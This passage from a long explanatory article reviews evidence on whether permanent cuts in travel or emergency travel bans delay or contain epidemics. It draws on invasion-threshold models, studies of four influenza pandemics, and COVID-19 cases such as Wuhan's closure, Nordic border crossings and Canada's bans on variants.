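Because a is less than 1, the disease reaches the second community before the outbreak in the first is noticeable. By the time that outbreak is noticeable, the second community has roughly n^(1 − a) infections. If n is ten million people and a is one half, that is about 3,000 infections, ignoring constant factors.

A travel ban at that moment does not remove those infections. Borgs and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the ban does not change the probability of a large outbreak in the second community or the share of people it infects, and adds negligible delay compared with the delay that already existed. Local measures are much more effective if they start at the same moment and bring the reproduction number below 1. Total infections in the second community then stay at around n^(1 − a), a tiny share of the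 population, even though people keep travelling.

The theorems also apply to permanent reductions in travel, although Borgs and colleagues don't present them that way. The gap between the two outbreaks grows with the logarithm of the inverse travel rate, as in the delay formula, but without local control the final size stays the same. With a tenth of the travel, the second community would have about 300 infections instead of 3,000 when the first outbreak becomes noticeable, which would make local control easier. If the community then brought local spread under control, its total would also be about a tenth as large.

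Borgs and colleagues also simulated two communities of ten million people in which some people have far more contacts than others, to check that the results don't depend on the simple contact network. R0 was about 3. They tested a travel ban and local measures that cut the infection rate to a fifth, both starting when 1% of the first community had caught the disease. The ban delayed the second community's peak only slightly, while the local measures prevented a noticeable outbreak.

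This comparison is rather unfair to travel bans, because one per cent of ten million is 100,000 infections, and a ban after the first hundred would have had a much better chance of working. Borgs and colleagues respond that true infections usually far exceed the cases that authorities detect. They accept that a strict ban could work if the populations are small enough and detection is early enough, and they conjecture that it would help modestly if travel is so rare that the disease might never spread between populations.

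The local measures, however, are very strong. With an R0 of 3, they must prevent more than two thirds of transmission until the epidemic in the first community is over. Even then, almost everyone in the second community is still susceptible, so a later importation could start an epidemic there.

### The global invasion threshold

A deep enough cut in travel can stop a disease from spreading between cities as well as delay it. Each city's epidemic lasts a limited time, and the disease goes no further if no traveller starts an outbreak in another city before it ends. The *global invasion threshold* is the level of travel below which this usually happens.

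Colizza and Vespignani (2007), in *Epidemic modeling in metapopulation systems with heterogeneous coupling pattern*, calculate how deep a cut in travel would stop spread between cities. They use a reproduction number for cities, R*, which is the average number of other cities to which one infected city spreads the disease early in the outbreak. If R* is below 1, the disease eventually stops reaching new cities, even when R0 is above 1 and it spreads well within each infected city.

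Let m be the chance that a resident travels on a given day, N the average population of a city, F the share of it that catches the disease, and D the average number of days a person is infectious. One city's epidemic then sends out m × N × F × D infected travellers. For an R0 just above 1, each starts an outbreak with probability of about R0 − 1. Multiplying these together, with a correction H for the shape of the network, gives

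R* = (R0 − 1) × m × N × F × D × H

H = (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩²

where k is a city's number of routes and the angle brackets mean an average over all cities. If every city has ten routes, H is 0.9. It is slightly below 1 because one of the routes leads back to the city that the infection came from. If nine cities in ten have five routes and the tenth has 55, the average is still ten, but H rises to 3.15. Travel would then have to be 3.5 times lower to contain the same disease. Hubs have this effect because they are easy for an infection to reach and pass it on to many other cities.

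The real airline network is far more uneven than this example. In a companion paper, *Invasion threshold in heterogeneous metapopulation networks* (2008), Colizza and Vespignani put realistic numbers into the formula and found that cutting travel tenfold would not be enough to contain an epidemic. In their simulations of networks of up to 100,000 populations, the disease invaded uneven networks at lower levels of travel than even ones. The formula gives only rough values because it is reliable only for an R0 close to 1, and this version treats all of a city's routes as equally busy.

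The size of the necessary cut is easier to see in a single city. Take a city of a million people where 58% catch the disease, each is infectious for five days, and one resident in 1,000 travels each day:

1,000,000 × 0.58 × 5 × 0.001 = 2,900 infected travellers

If one importation in three takes hold, as for an R0 of 1.5, these travellers start about 970 outbreaks. Many will be in the same places, so the number of newly infected cities will be lower. A 90% cut in travel still leaves about 97 outbreaks, and a 99% cut about ten. Travel must fall by about 99.9%, from 1,000 travellers a day to one, before the expected number drops below one. Even then, the city has a roughly 60% chance of starting at least one outbreak elsewhere.

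This example assumes the epidemic runs its full course while people travel as usual. If the city stopped its epidemic after 1% of residents had caught the disease, it would send out only 50 infected travellers, and a 94% cut in travel would be enough.

### Which diseases a cut could contain

The required cut depends heavily on R0, because a less infectious disease infects fewer people at the source and each infected traveller is less likely to start an outbreak. The next table shows the required cut at different values of R0 for the same city, with 1,000 travellers a day and a five-day infectious period.

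| R0 | Share of the city infected | Outbreaks seeded without a cut | Cut that brings this to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 2% | 1 | None |
| 1.05 | 9% | 22 | 95.5% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 80 | 98.8% |
| 1.2 | 31% | 260 | 99.6% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 970 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 80% | 2,000 | 99.95% |
| 3 | 94% | 3,100 | 99.97% |

*Age-specific contacts and travel patterns in the spatial spread of 2009 H1N1* (Apolloni, Poletto and Colizza, 2013) gives comparable figures for a network that resembles the world's airline routes. R* was about 10 for an R0 of 1.05 and about 1,000 for an R0 of 2. Since R* is proportional to travel in the model, bringing it below 1 to contain the disease would take a cut of about 90% in the first case and 99.9% in the second. In a less uneven network R* was about ten times lower, so containment would still take a cut of about 99% for an R0 of 2.

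The model by Apolloni and colleagues separates children from adults. Adults make up about 93% of air passengers, but children drive most local outbreaks of influenza, so in most of the countries they studied an infected traveller is less likely than an infected schoolchild to start a local outbreak. This and existing immunity among older people both lower R*. Neither was enough to contain the 2009 influenza, even when they also cut all travel by half, roughly the amount by which air traffic to and from Mexico fell that spring.

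School holidays made more difference. British contact surveys suggested that they lowered the reproduction number of influenza by 25% to 35%, to about 1.05. At that value, the model placed European countries close to the threshold. In the table above, lowering R0 from 1.5 to 1.05 raises the tolerable number of travellers from one a day to about 45. A travel restriction that would fail on its own can therefore work when combined with local measures.

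A smaller cut in travel can stop spread if R0 is low, if people are infectious only briefly, or if they are too ill to travel while infectious. Superspreading reduces the required cut only slightly. With an R0 of 2.6, extreme variation in how many people each case infects, as in early COVID-19, lowers the chance that an imported case takes hold from 62% to 14%, but the required cut falls only from 99.96% to about 99.8%.

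A disease needs an R0 of about 1.4 to infect half a population, and containing it in this example would take a cut in travel of nearly 99.9%. No plausible permanent reduction in flying would therefore contain the most widespread pandemics. A less infectious disease could still be catastrophic if it were deadly enough. With an R0 of 1.1 and a fatality rate of 50%, it would kill about 9% of the population, several times the share that died in 1918. Containing it would take a cut of 98.8%.

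Travel restrictions need to achieve only part of the reduction, because the effects of independent measures multiply. If permanent policy halved travel, an emergency ban stopped 98% of the remaining travel, and quarantine caught 90% of the infected people who still arrived, the number of infected travellers entering the community would fall by 99.9%. Without the permanent cut, it would fall by 99.8%.

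## Permanently lower travel: the record of four influenza pandemics

If the theory above is right, a pandemic should reach a country with less travel than its neighbours slightly later but cause about as many deaths there in the end. Clemens and Ginn tested this on the influenza pandemics that began in 1889, 1918, 1957 and 2009. They studied ordinary travel before each outbreak rather than emergency bans, so their results are directly relevant to the case for flying less.

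### Which pandemics, and what data

Clemens and Ginn looked for pandemics that were over, had spread fast and had killed people in many countries. Only these four had the necessary records. COVID-19 was still going on in 2020, so they used it only to compare how fast pandemics spread. SARS and Ebola had caused many deaths in only a few countries, HIV had taken decades to spread, and the influenza pandemic of 1968 had national death estimates for just six countries. The IZA Institute of Labor Economics published the study in a series for preliminary work. Clemens and Ginn had registered their analysis plan in a form that nobody could change later, which made it harder to choose tests based on their results.

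Good travel data exist only for the 2009 pandemic. For 2008, the year before it began, Clemens and Ginn estimated all arrivals in each country, including foreign visitors, returning residents and immigrants. Most of their data come from governments' reports to the United Nations tourism agency, but 42 countries had submitted none for that year. Clemens and Ginn filled the gaps with a machine-learning model that predicts travel between two countries from their populations, incomes, distance apart and direct flights. The model's estimates make up only 4% of trips worldwide, but an average of 30% of each country's trips.

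The arrival date is the date of a country's first reported case. For deaths in 2009, Clemens and Ginn used two measures:

- Simonsen and colleagues had estimated deaths from respiratory disease, using records from 26 countries and a statistical model for 185 others.
- Clemens and Ginn made their own estimates for 99 countries, counting deaths from influenza-like illness among people aged 15 to 49 above the trend of the surrounding years. The 2009 virus was unusually dangerous at those ages.

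### Arrival dates in 2009

Across 184 countries, halving a country's incoming trips was associated with the pandemic arriving 11.8 days later (95% confidence interval 9 to 14), and a 90% cut with it arriving 39 days later (31 to 48). These estimates give more weight to countries at the centre of the world's travel network. For immigration, the delays were similar, at 10 and 35 days. The paper's text describes the trips as per capita, but the calculation uses each country's total. With trips per resident, the delays fall to about 8 and 26 days.

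All of these estimates are longer than the delay formula predicts. For an influenza that doubles every four days, the formula gives about a third of the main estimates. Part of the gap may be real, because the virus often reached remote countries through several others and could be delayed on each leg. Another part is probably due to late detection. Guinea's arrival date comes from a World Health Organization update of April 2010, a year after the pandemic became known. Countries with few visitors also tend to have few laboratories, so the virus may have circulated in some of them for months before anyone confirmed a case. The true effect of travel on arrival would then be smaller than 12 days. Travel also explains only about 30% of the variation in arrival dates.

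### Speed of spread from 1889 to 2020

For the earlier pandemics, Clemens and Ginn had no country-by-country travel figures, so they compared time periods. Passenger arrivals in the United States from overseas grew more than 77-fold between 1910 and 2015. International tourist arrivals worldwide rose from 25 million in 1950 to 1.5 billion in 2019. If travel largely determines how fast a pandemic spreads, recent pandemics should have spread much faster than earlier ones.

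They measured the time from when a virus was first recorded outside its country of origin to when half of the people outside that country lived somewhere with a recorded case. This took about two weeks for the deadly autumn wave of 1918, three weeks in 2009, five weeks for COVID-19, six weeks in 1957 and just under eight weeks in 1889. In the Center for Global Development's *New Research* (2020), a press release for the study, Clemens said, "Pandemics reached most of the world within two months a century ago".

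Troop movements may have sped up the spread of the 1918 virus. Clemens and Ginn reply that the pandemics without such movements took only a few weeks longer to spread. They also argue that the viruses were similar enough to compare. The 1918 and 2009 viruses were both H1N1 influenza, and the 1889 and 1957 viruses were probably both H2N2, though some researchers suspect that a coronavirus caused the 1889 pandemic. Published estimates of R0 for the four pandemics range from 1.2 to 2.4.

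The small differences are consistent with travel affecting speed, because the delay formula also predicts small ones. With 77 times less travel, a disease that doubles every four days would arrive only about 24 days later. The 1889 virus took about five weeks longer than the 2009 virus to reach the median person's country, which is the same order of magnitude as the predicted delay. Chance, war and record-keeping could easily account for differences of this size.

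The choice of starting point affects the comparison more. The 1889 influenza was first reliably reported in early June in Bukhara, in what is now Uzbekistan, and the first record of it outside the Russian Empire is from France on 17 November. Counting from Bukhara, it took about seven months to reach the median person's country, whereas COVID-19 took less than three months from the first known cases in December 2019. Poor links out of Central Asia may have delayed the earlier virus for months, a stage the headline comparison leaves out. Summer weather and thin records could also explain the slow start, so this is only weak evidence that less travel once delayed the spread by more than the headline figures suggest.

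The measure is also coarse because it counts a whole country as reached once a single case is reported there. One infected sailor in Bombay would have added all of India to the total, even if the disease took months to reach most Indians. One of the two economists said in a late 2020 interview for the Migration Policy Institute podcast episode *Could Curbing Globalization Prevent Future Pandemics?* that COVID-19 reached the median person later than the 1889 influenza had, but the paper's figures show the reverse.

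### Did later arrival save lives?

Clemens and Ginn next compared arrival dates with total deaths per head. If delay helps, places the virus reached later should have had fewer deaths per head.

| Pandemic and measure of deaths | Places compared | Where the virus arrived later |
|---|---|---|
| 1889, first wave | 34 cities | No detectable difference |
| 1918, autumn wave | 45 countries | No detectable difference |
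| 1918, spring and autumn waves | 50 countries | More deaths |
| 1957 | 34 countries | No detectable difference |
| 2009, mostly imputed deaths | 162 countries | More deaths |
| 2009, directly reported deaths | 25 countries | No detectable difference |
| 2009, excess deaths at ages 15 to 49 | 64 countries | More deaths |

No row shows fewer deaths where the virus arrived later. Mauritius held off the autumn wave of 1918 for eight months and still suffered heavily. Across both waves of that pandemic, each month of delay was associated with about 17% more deaths. Much of this association reflects poverty. When Clemens and Ginn adjusted for income and child mortality, the estimate fell by more than half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Immunity may also have contributed, because people who caught the milder spring virus were substantially protected against the autumn one.

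For 2009, Clemens and Ginn describe the result for ages 15 to 49 as indistinguishable from zero, but its standard error implies that it is significant at the 5% level, with later arrival associated with more deaths. It is no longer significant once they control for income, urbanisation and health care. Later arrival plausibly goes with more deaths because poorer countries recorded the virus later and were less able to treat the sick, not because the delay itself caused deaths.

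The 1889 data cover cities in Europe and the United States that the disease reached within a few months of each other, so they can't be used to test the effect of a long delay. They also stop in February 1890, before the second wave, and stopping early can be misleading. In 1891 Sheffield had the highest influenza death rate recorded in England during the whole pandemic, but a count of only the opening weeks of the second wave would have suggested that the virus arrived there late and had a mild effect.

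For the 25 countries with directly reported deaths in 2009, the paper's standard errors imply that, after adjusting for income and health care, a 12-day delay could have been associated with anything from over a quarter fewer deaths to over a quarter more. That range is too wide to rule out a large benefit. The larger sample for ages 15 to 49 gives a narrower range, from 1% fewer deaths to 24% more. If the adjustments are adequate, a 12-day delay saved few people in that age group in 2009.

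### Travel and deaths in 2009

For the 2009 pandemic, Clemens and Ginn could also compare travel directly with deaths. Countries with fewer trips per resident had higher death rates. Halving trips per resident was associated with about 11% more deaths using Simonsen and colleagues' estimates, and about 22% more using Clemens and Ginn's own.

The first of these figures is partly circular. Simonsen and colleagues' model estimated deaths for countries with missing data from characteristics such as income and doctors per head, so the model itself may have produced some of the higher mortality in poorer countries, which also have less air travel. Clemens and Ginn dropped the imputed countries when they adjusted for wealth, urbanisation and health care. The link between travel and deaths then disappeared, and the quality of health care was the only characteristic consistently related to mortality.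 A 2017 analysis by Morales, Paget and Spreeuwenberg, which Clemens and Ginn cite, had also found no association between international air traffic and deaths in 2009.

The lack of a detectable link does not rule out a worthwhile effect. In the larger adjusted sample, of 67 countries, the data are compatible with halving travel leading to anything from about 13% fewer deaths to 37% more. In a pandemic that killed 50 million people, 13% would be 6.5 million lives. The evidence therefore rules out halving travel preventing most deaths from a disease like the 2009 influenza, but it could still prevent some.

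Adjusting for wealth and health care could also hide some benefits of travel, because trade and scientific exchange may help a country become richer and treat its patients better. Clemens and Ginn don't present the results as purely causal.

### What four influenza pandemics leave open

The choice of pandemics favours the conclusion that delay is short. Clemens and Ginn excluded slow-spreading diseases, which a cut in travel would delay most. The HIV strain most common outside Africa reached Haiti around 1966 and the United States around 1969, then spread through the rest of the world between 1981 and 2001. Effective drug combinations arrived in the mid-1990s, so a country reached ten years later could have treated many more patients.

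All four diseases also became pandemics, so the data leave out any outbreaks that low travel may have kept within a region. The threshold calculations suggest that this omission matters mainly for infections with an R0 close to 1, or for people almost cut off from the world.

The country comparisons also test differences in travel between countries, not a worldwide cut. A country with little travel in 2009 was still exposed to a virus that spread freely among its neighbours. Clemens and Ginn measured each country's own deaths, so their data can't show whether a worldwide cut would stagger epidemics enough for one region to help another.

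None of the four pandemics came close to destroying a civilisation. A disease that killed a third of the people it infected would probably change behaviour much more, and people might use a week's warning better, or they might panic and waste it.

### Early evidence from COVID-19

Keita found in 2020 that COVID-19 reached countries with more international travel sooner, which fits the theory. Other early studies seemed to contradict it. Lee and colleagues and Ahsan and colleagues, studying countries that many migrants leave, found more infections and deaths in the areas with the most migration. Clemens and Ginn answer that while an epidemic is still growing, a place where it began earlier will always have more deaths on any given date, so only the final toll can show whether travel raised the total.

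In the Migration Policy Institute interview, they offered Thailand as a counterexample. Before the pandemic, it received about twice as many travellers from China each day as the United States did, and on 13 January 2020 it recorded the first case outside China. It did not restrict travel from China until late March, about two months after the United States. Yet at Thailand's death rate, the United States would have had 284 deaths by late 2020 instead of 250,000. They called this an illustration, not a proof. The example also compares two unfinished epidemics, the mistake they had identified in the studies of migration. Still, it shows that heavy travel from the source of an outbreak need not lead to heavy losses in the first year.

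### The case for a permanent cut

The best-known argument for lasting limits on travel is *Trade and travel in the time of epidemics* (Voth, 2020), an essay from the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. It opens with a ship that reached Marseille from the eastern Mediterranean in 1720 with plague on board and a cargo of textiles. The port quarantined the ship, then gave in to merchants who wanted the cloth for a fair. About 100,000 people died. Soldiers guarded a wall across Provence, and the rest of Europe largely escaped.

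Voth argues that most of globalisation's enormous economic gains come from the free movement of goods and capital. Goods spread few diseases, so governments could restrict people's travel without restricting trade. In his view, several foreign holidays a year are not obviously worth an outbreak every few years. Under his proposal, countries where people regularly sell and eat wild animals would lose the right to unrestricted travel, and anyone arriving from them would need a medical examination and perhaps weeks in quarantine. This "virtual plague wall" would also put pressure on those countries to change the practices that let viruses jump from animals to people.

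Marseille is an awkward example for the general case, because travel in 1720 was tiny by modern standards and one ship was still enough to bring the plague. Quarantine would have helped, as the wall did, but a 50% cut in shipping would probably only have postponed it. The proposal to penalise dangerous animal markets is stronger, because it could prevent outbreaks instead of delaying them. Clemens and Ginn's results are not evidence for or against that proposal.

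Other writers reach similar conclusions with different arguments. Pueyo, in *Jevons' paradox and a tax on aviation to prevent the next pandemic*, compares disease control with fuel efficiency. Jevons' paradox is that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. Similarly, better medicine makes dense cities, fast transport and industrial farming possible, and these help new diseases spread. This may explain why the danger keeps returning, but a tax would help only if it cut travel enough to change the outcome. *An argument for ongoing travel quarantines* likens a travel quarantine to the two-week Atlantic crossings of the past. Those crossings did not stop influenza, which can keep passing between passengers until the ship arrives, even as each patient recovers.

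Clemens and Ginn respond to proposals for a permanent tax or quota on travel by comparing them to a law that makes airliners cruise at 250 miles an hour instead of 500. Passengers who fear a crash might welcome such a law, but there is little reason to think it would save lives, and it would keep aircraft in the air for longer. In the same way, less travel makes a pandemic arrive more slowly without making it less deadly. Clemens and Ginn think this is a better comparison than road speed limits, which seem similar because drivers who speed and travellers who carry infections both put other people at risk. The airliner comparison suits a disease that will spread everywhere anyway, but it would fail for one that a cut in travel could keep out of a country altogether.

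They also stress that the restrictions would have to last a long time, because nobody knows when the next pandemic will begin. People might give up half their travel for decades to delay a pandemic by a week or two, and lose some of the contacts that help scientists detect new diseases and develop vaccines.

Voth's strongest argument is about rare disasters. The next virus might be as infectious as COVID-19 and kill 10% of its victims, as SARS did, or 30%, as the related disease MERS did. Hundreds of millions might die, and even a small reduction in that risk could be worth almost any price. The essay values a life at about $10 million. At that rate, the 22.1 million excess deaths of the COVID-19 pandemic cost some $221 trillion, about twice what the world produces in a year. Preventing 1% of those deaths would be worth around $2 trillion, but Clemens and Ginn could not detect an effect nearly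 that small.

This argument justifies a permanent cut in travel only if the cut lowers the risk, and Voth doesn't estimate how much it would. A virus that spreads like COVID-19 would be far above the global invasion threshold even with half of today's travel, so it would still reach almost every country.

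## Emergency travel restrictions against influenza and COVID-19

Emergency restrictions can reduce travel much more than permanent ones, but they start later. In simulations of influenza, this delay usually cancelled most of the benefit. Researchers could then check this result against the pandemics of 2009 and 2020.

### Influenza simulations

In the mid-2000s, the spread of H5N1 bird flu raised the question of whether grounding aircraft could delay a pandemic until enough vaccine was ready. Cooper, Pitman and colleagues (2006), in *Delaying the International Spread of Pandemic Influenza*, simulated the spread of pandemic flu among 105 cities using 2002 flight data. They fitted the model to the 1968 pandemic, and the simulated epidemic peaks differed from the real ones by an average of 31 days. In their main simulation, a new virus appears in Hong Kong on 1 June. Hong Kong restricts travel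 after 1,000 symptomatic cases, and every other city does so after its first 100.

Restrictions delayed the pandemic only slightly unless they stopped more than 99% of air travel from affected cities. Even with a 99.9% cut, most cities had only a small chance of escaping the pandemic. Delays of six months or more were common only if cities acted after only a few cases. Measures that reduced local transmission typically delayed the pandemic longer and were weakened less by a late start. The most extreme restrictions could work well against a virus to which 90% of people were already immune, because few people then caught it and could carry it abroad.

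Hollingsworth, Ferguson and Anderson reached similar conclusions the same year with a simpler global model, according to *Controlling Pandemic Flu* (Epstein, Goedecke and colleagues, 2007).

The last few per cent of a cut in travel matter most. *Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings*, a 2020 review by Ryu and colleagues, lists the average delays in one simulation with an R0 of 1.8. An 80% cut delayed the export of infection by 5.3 days, a 90% cut by 11.7 days and a 99% cut by 131.7 days. Under the delay formula, increasing the cut from 90% to 99% should only double the delay. The simulated increase is probably much larger because the formula assumes endless exponential growth. With so few travellers, the epidemic at the source can peak before an infected person leaves, and after that its growth no longer makes up for the missing passengers.

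Such a deep cut also has to cover every route. Mateus and colleagues' 2014 review, *Effectiveness of travel restrictions in the rapid containment of human influenza*, includes Chong and Ying Zee's simulation of the 2009 pandemic in Hong Kong. At an R0 of 1.4, stopping 99% of air travel delayed the peak by up to two weeks. Stopping 99% of land travel as well raised the delay to 3.5 weeks, and adding sea travel raised it to three months. At an R0 of 1.7, a 90% cut on all three routes had no significant effect on the date of the peak. *Lessons from past pandemics* reports that none of the 90% or 99% cuts made the epidemic more than 10% smaller.

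### When a delay causes more infections

The argument that timing doesn't affect an epidemic's final size assumes a constant R0. Influenza spreads more easily in winter, so a delay can move an epidemic into a better or a worse season. Epstein and colleagues studied this with a model of 155 cities, 34 of them in the United States. In the model, R0 is 1.7 all year in the tropics, but elsewhere it peaks in midwinter. At New York's latitude, it falls to about 0.8 in July by its equations, so an epidemic there shrinks. Once a city has had 1,000 cases, the model removes 95% of travel to and from it.

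| Start of the pandemic | Extra days before the first US case | US infections without restrictions | US infections with restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, January | 13.5 | 82.8 million | 96.4 million |
| London, January | 0 | 76.5 million | 92.5 million |
| Sydney, January | 27.1 | 84.4 million | 101.0 million |
| Hong Kong, July | 13.5 | 102.4 million | 102.4 million |
| Sydney, July | 6.7 | 102.5 million | 102.0 million |

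In the 34 American cities, a pandemic that starts in Hong Kong in January causes a small first wave, which summer interrupts. Without travel restrictions, 18 million people there have caught the virus after six months and are immune when winter comes, compared with only 3 million with restrictions. The restrictions therefore leave more people susceptible when R0 is highest, and the winter wave is large enough to raise total infections in these cities by 16%. A pandemic that starts in July infects most of its victims in a single cold season with or without restrictions, so the total barely changes.

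Restrictions can have this effect even when they don't delay the first case. If the outbreak starts in London, flights are so frequent that the virus reaches the United States within a week, before London has had 1,000 cases. Restrictions imposed after that still shrink the first wave by more than half and leave more people to be infected in the second.

Epstein and colleagues concluded that restrictions are sometimes useful and sometimes harmful, depending partly on how people use the delay they cause. They also simulated vaccinating 0.1% of susceptible people a day. For the July outbreak in Hong Kong, vaccination alone reduced American infections from 102.4 million to 73.0 million, and adding travel restrictions reduced them to 56.9 million. For the January outbreak, vaccination alone left 16.4 million infections, and adding restrictions raised the total to 17.9 million.

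These combined results are optimistic because vaccination starts at the same 1,000-case threshold as the travel restrictions. Epstein and colleagues accept that two or three weeks is too short to develop and mass-produce a new vaccine. The danger of a larger winter wave also depends on people doing nothing during the summer. A country that used those months to prepare its hospitals or plan school closures could still be better off with the restrictions.

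### The pandemic of 2009

When H1N1 influenza emerged in Mexico in spring 2009, some governments restricted travel there and many people chose to cancel trips. International air traffic to and from Mexico fell by about 40% in May and recovered over about three months. Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues (2011), in *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1*, estimated how much this delayed the pandemic. They divided the world into 3,362 areas in 220 countries and linked them by flights and commuting. They chose an R0 of 1.75 to match the order in which countries reported their first cases, and then simulated the pandemic again with normal travel.

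The fall in traffic, of about 40%, delayed the virus's arrival in other countries by an average of less than three days. A 90% cut, starting the day after the international alert, would have delayed it by about two weeks. At the growth rate implied by the model, the delay formula gives almost the same results, with a delay of 2.8 days for a 40% cut and about 13 days for a 90% cut.

Acting sooner would not have helped much. Bajardi and colleagues simulated starting the 90% cut six weeks before the alert, and the delay was still less than 20 days in every country they examined. This fits the delay formula, in which the delay depends on the size of the cut and not on its date. Starting early helps much more when the ban stops nearly everyone.

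The formula and the simulation agree, but this shows only that they share the same logic. Evidence from real events is scarce, and only one of the ten studies of travel restrictions reviewed by Ryu and colleagues used any. In that study, Brownstein and colleagues examined the influenza season after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when international flight volume fell by 27%. American influenza deaths peaked about two weeks late, whereas the formula predicts a delay of only two or three days for a cut of that size. The fall in domestic flights may explain some of the difference, but the timing of influenza seasons also varies without any change in travel, and this was a single season.

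### The closure of Wuhan

China closed off Wuhan, the city where COVID-19 emerged, on 23 January 2020. *The effect of travel restrictions*, a 2020 modelling study by Chinazzi and colleagues, found that the virus had already reached other Chinese cities by then, so the closure only modestly delayed its spread within mainland China. The closure helped other countries more. It initially reduced cases exported from China by 77%, but exports began to grow again after two to three weeks as outbreaks expanded in other Chinese cities.

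Chinazzi and colleagues also simulated further cuts of up to 90% in travel to and from mainland China. These had only a modest effect unless local transmission also fell considerably. The delay formula helps to explain this, because halving the growth rate at the source through masks, distancing or isolation doubles the delay from the same travel cut.

Preventing most exported cases may delay an epidemic only briefly. *Assessing the Impact of Reduced Travel on Exportation Dynamics* estimates that reduced travel prevented 226 exported cases between 28 January and 7 February 2020, about 70% of the expected number. But it lowered the probability of a major epidemic in Japan by only 7% to 20%, and the median delay there was two days. Cutting the number of infected travellers by 70% reduces the risk by less than 70%, because a single imported case can be enough to start an epidemic.

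### When imported cases matter

Russell and colleagues proposed in 2021, as a rough test, that travel restrictions can help to control an epidemic if imported cases exceed about 1% of new infections. Two studies of COVID-19 data show when this happens and why the test isn't sufficient.

In spring 2020, Sweden had far more COVID-19 infections than Denmark, Finland and Norway. In *The influence of cross-border mobility on the COVID-19 epidemic in Nordic countries*, Shubin, Brustad and colleagues (2024) combined hospital admissions with 2020 counts of people crossing borders by air, road, rail and ferry. They estimated the share of each country's new infections that was due to cross-border travel, after subtracting the infected people who left.

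The share of new infections due to travel peaked at about 40% in Finland, 30% in Norway and only 4% in Denmark. The Finnish peak came in early summer, when the country had roughly 55 new infections a day, so travel accounted for about 22 of them. Without travel, the virus would have been declining in Finland and Norway during the summer, but imported infections were enough to reverse this.

Shubin and colleagues found that travel mattered only when a country had few infections, the country travellers came from had many, and enough people travelled between the two. In their model, closing Finland's or Norway's borders in May or June greatly reduced infections over the next 50 days, while closing them after August had very little effect. Border traffic hardly mattered for Sweden, which had the most infections.

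Shubin and colleagues assumed in their model that people would have behaved the same way with closed borders, which is doubtful. Fewer cases might have made people less careful, and the closure might have frightened them into staying at home. For this reason, the researchers limited the simulations to 50 days.

### Canada's bans on new variants

A new variant can briefly recreate the conditions of an early pandemic, because it is common in one country and rare elsewhere. In response to five COVID-19 variants, Canada banned flights or tightened checks on travellers from the places where scientists first found them. *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions* (McLaughlin, Montoya et al., 2025) used virus genomes to estimate the effect of these measures.

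They built family trees of the virus from up to 50,000 genomes per variant. They counted an introduction wherever a Canadian branch grew from a foreign one, and inferred the likely source country from the surrounding genomes. To estimate what would have happened without the restrictions, they assumed that introductions would have kept the same relationship to cases in the source country as in the days just before the restrictions began. They then simulated the outbreaks that the extra introductions would have caused.

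| Variant | Main measure and target | Introductions prevented | Diagnosed cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Flight ban, United Kingdom | 97 | 265,000 |
| Beta | Extra screening, South Africa | 5 | 5,400 |
| Gamma | Extra screening, Brazil | None | About 100 at most |
| Delta | Flight ban, India | 903 | 701,000 |
| Omicron | Entry ban for foreigners, southern Africa | 10 | 660 |

McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that Canada avoided about 971,000 diagnosed cases (range 321,000 to just over a million) and 561 deaths, counting only patients in intensive care.

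The genomes give good evidence that the Indian flight ban reduced introductions from India. Before the ban, 95% of the Delta branches in Canada came from India. Within four weeks of the ban, the rate at which new ones arrived from India had fallen more than sevenfold. By late June 2021 more were arriving from the United States and Europe, but the ban continued until late September. Travellers could also get around it by flying through a third country. The Omicron measures failed because the variant had already spread. About 72% of introductions of its first main lineage that led to further known cases came from the United States, and only 1% to 2% from Africa.

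Imported cases easily passed the 1% test before both bans. For Delta, introductions equalled 38% of new diagnoses in the preceding week, and for Omicron they outnumbered diagnoses. A high share of imported cases therefore doesn't mean a ban on one country will work. The cases must also come mainly from that country, and travellers must have no easy way around the ban.

The totals for cases prevented are much less convincing. By the study's estimates, the Indian ban kept about 5,100 travellers away and prevented 903 introductions. For both figures to be right, more than one in six of those travellers would have had to start a separate introduction, which seems far too many even during a severe wave. The estimates for the British ban, 724 travellers and 97 introductions, have the same problem.

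The simulated outbreaks also look too large. In the simulation, each Alpha introduction that the ban prevented would have led to about 2,700 diagnosed cases, while the introductions that actually happened led to fewer than 500 on average. Early introductions have longer to grow, which may explain part of this gap. Most importantly, the calculation treats introductions as independent, so doubling them roughly doubles the cases. In the standard model, outbreaks in the same population draw on the same susceptible people, and a country with rising infections would probably have tightened its rules. McLaughlin and colleagues reply that Canada's population was spread out and still largely susceptible in 2021, but they accept that their totals are an upper bound if these assumptions fail.

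### Why the effects are hard to isolate

Governments seldom use one measure at a time. *The adoption of international travel measures* (Grépin, Song and colleagues, 2024) counts 11,431 measures that countries and territories adopted in 2020. More than 60% of the World Health Organization's member states had acted before it declared an international emergency on 30 January. Quarantine made up 22% of the measures, testing 18% and full border closures only 3%, although about half of member states closed their borders completely at some point.

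Many travel restrictions overlapped with school closures, limits on gatherings and lockdowns. Governments also tend to restrict travel when infections are rising, so a simple comparison can make a useful ban look harmful. Some travellers stay at home by choice, as they did in 2009, and researchers can mistake this for an effect of government restrictions. Changes in testing can also distort the data, and countries often test travellers more than residents.

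Researchers therefore rely on models to estimate what would have happened without a measure. Studies of domestic measures have the same problem. Ashcroft, McSwiggan and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, reviewed 97 studies of domestic COVID-19 measures, 85 of them modelling studies. The best evidence, for letting the contacts of infected people leave isolation after testing, was only of moderate certainty. For most other measures, the evidence was very uncertain or inconclusive.

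Reviews mostly agree that travel restrictions delay epidemics without containing them. Mateus and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support using restrictions alone to contain influenza, and Ryu and colleagues expected restrictions and border closures to have limited effects on a pandemic, as *Lessons from past pandemics* reports. Both reviews rely heavily on simulations, so their agreement partly reflects similar assumptions.

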